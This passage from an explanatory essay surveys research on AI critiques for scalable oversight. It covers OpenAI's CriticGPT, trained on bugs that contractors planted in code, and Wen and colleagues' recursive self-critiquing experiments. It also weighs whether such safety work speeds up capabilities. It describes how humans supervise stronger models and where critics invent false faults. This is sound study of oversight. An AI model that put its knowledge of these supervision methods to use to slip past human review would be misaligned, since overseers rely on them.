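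They count *Constitutional AI* as self-correction, along with self-debugging, *RARR*, Kim and colleagues' method, and Ganguli and colleagues' study of moral self-correction. *Constitutional AI* lists scaling supervision as its first aim, but its method replaces human judgements of harm instead of improving them, so it falls outside this narrower definition. McAleese and colleagues name the critique paper as their closest predecessor and don't cite *Self-Refine*, *Reflexion* or *CRITIC*. Jan Leike is an author of both their paper and the critique paper.

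Their system, CriticGPT, extends the 2022 design. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the rankings were used to train a GPT-4 model with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience and took about 50 minutes per critique.

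More complaints catch more real bugs but also produce more false ones. McAleese and colleagues handled this by sampling 28 critiques of each answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h.$$

Here $r$ is the score from a model trained to predict the contractors' ratings, $h$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on thoroughness. With a larger $\lambda$, critiques identify more bugs but also include more invented ones.

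Adding people improved the same trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and teams of contractors and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than the model alone while catching about as many. Prompted refinement had removed the people, so nobody could delete a bad criticism before the model acted on it.

McAleese and colleagues took a caution from the self-correction papers but did not base their method on them. Citing Huang and colleagues, they note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets extra information at the correction stage.

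Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They don't cite Self-Refine, Reflexion or the critique paper. They cite CRITIC as an example of helping a judge with tools, which they think improves judgment only up to a limit, and they cite Huang and Kamoi for evidence that models criticise themselves badly.

Wen and colleagues propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and that this continues at higher levels. Two people answer a question, then a critic compares the answers, explains the comparison and gives an answer of their own. At the next level, someone compares two such critiques, and the pattern repeats. Each level uses everything below it, so a critique takes about as much effort as three answers, a critique of critiques as much as five, and the level above as much as seven. Wen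 and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote requiring the same effort, the sort of control that Huang and colleagues had applied to debates between models.

They tested 32 people on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% for a single answer to 82.5% for a critique and 90.6% for a critique of critiques. A vote among critiques scored 86.6% on maths, and on the other four sets the best vote came within 1.6 points of the critique of critiques, or about one question. A third level of critique, tried on two of the sets, beat the best vote by 2.6 and 3.9 points. The evidence for the recursion is therefore weaker than the rise from 66% to 91% suggests, since a vote produces most of that rise.

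The method is for oversight, so the more important test had people judge a model that was better than they were. On hard maths questions, people scored 43.8% alone, while Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 63.3%. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 68.8%. Their score rose to 70.3% at the next level, then fell to 65.6% at the one after.

Without people, models that criticised their own answers seldom improved on their first attempts. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers it compared were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5%, little better than chance, when only one was right. Wen and colleagues conclude that models need training to criticise well, and cite McAleese and colleagues on the point.

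### Did the safety work make models more capable?

Some safety researchers worry that alignment research speeds up the progress it is meant to make safe. Applied to critiques, the argument is that a published method for getting a model to find faults in its answers, intended to help people supervise it, also lets anyone get better answers from it. Developers have a commercial reason to use the method to improve answers and drop the human reader, who is slow and expensive. Models would then become more capable, and so harder to supervise, without any improvement in supervision.

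Kim and colleagues' computer-using agent fits this argument because it relied on the oversight papers' finding about self-criticism and was unrelated to supervision.

McAleese and colleagues define oversight by its purpose, which is to improve the judge and not the model, so their distinction doesn't settle a worry about effects. They also want better judges because better judgements should train better models. They had no affordable way to test this, so they assumed that catching more bugs in the training data would lead to a better model. They acknowledge a more direct risk too, that attackers with access to source code could use strong bug detection to find ways in, though they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to change much.

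The usual reply is that refinement was obvious once models could follow instructions. Researchers in text editing, fact-checking and program repair had each built part of the loop before the spring of 2023, which supports this view. The method also needs little equipment, so many people could try it and somebody would soon have done so. Liang and colleagues complain that a "low entry barrier" to work on model responses has led to many weak papers.

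One weak point in the reply is the phrase "once models could follow instructions". OpenAI taught its models to do that with RLHF, which came partly from alignment research, so the complaint may still apply at an earlier step. Loops on code are an exception, because they also worked without RLHF.

The two sides differ mainly on how soon other groups would have found the same methods, and on how much capability the methods added. For prompted loops, both look small, since other groups were months away at most and the loops did little for reasoning without outside feedback. Trained critics are a stronger case for the worry. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by what they call a naive extrapolation, that a model without their critic training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many of the hidden bugs. Reaching that level took months of paid work by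 contractors, and nobody would have found it just by prompting a chatbot for criticism.
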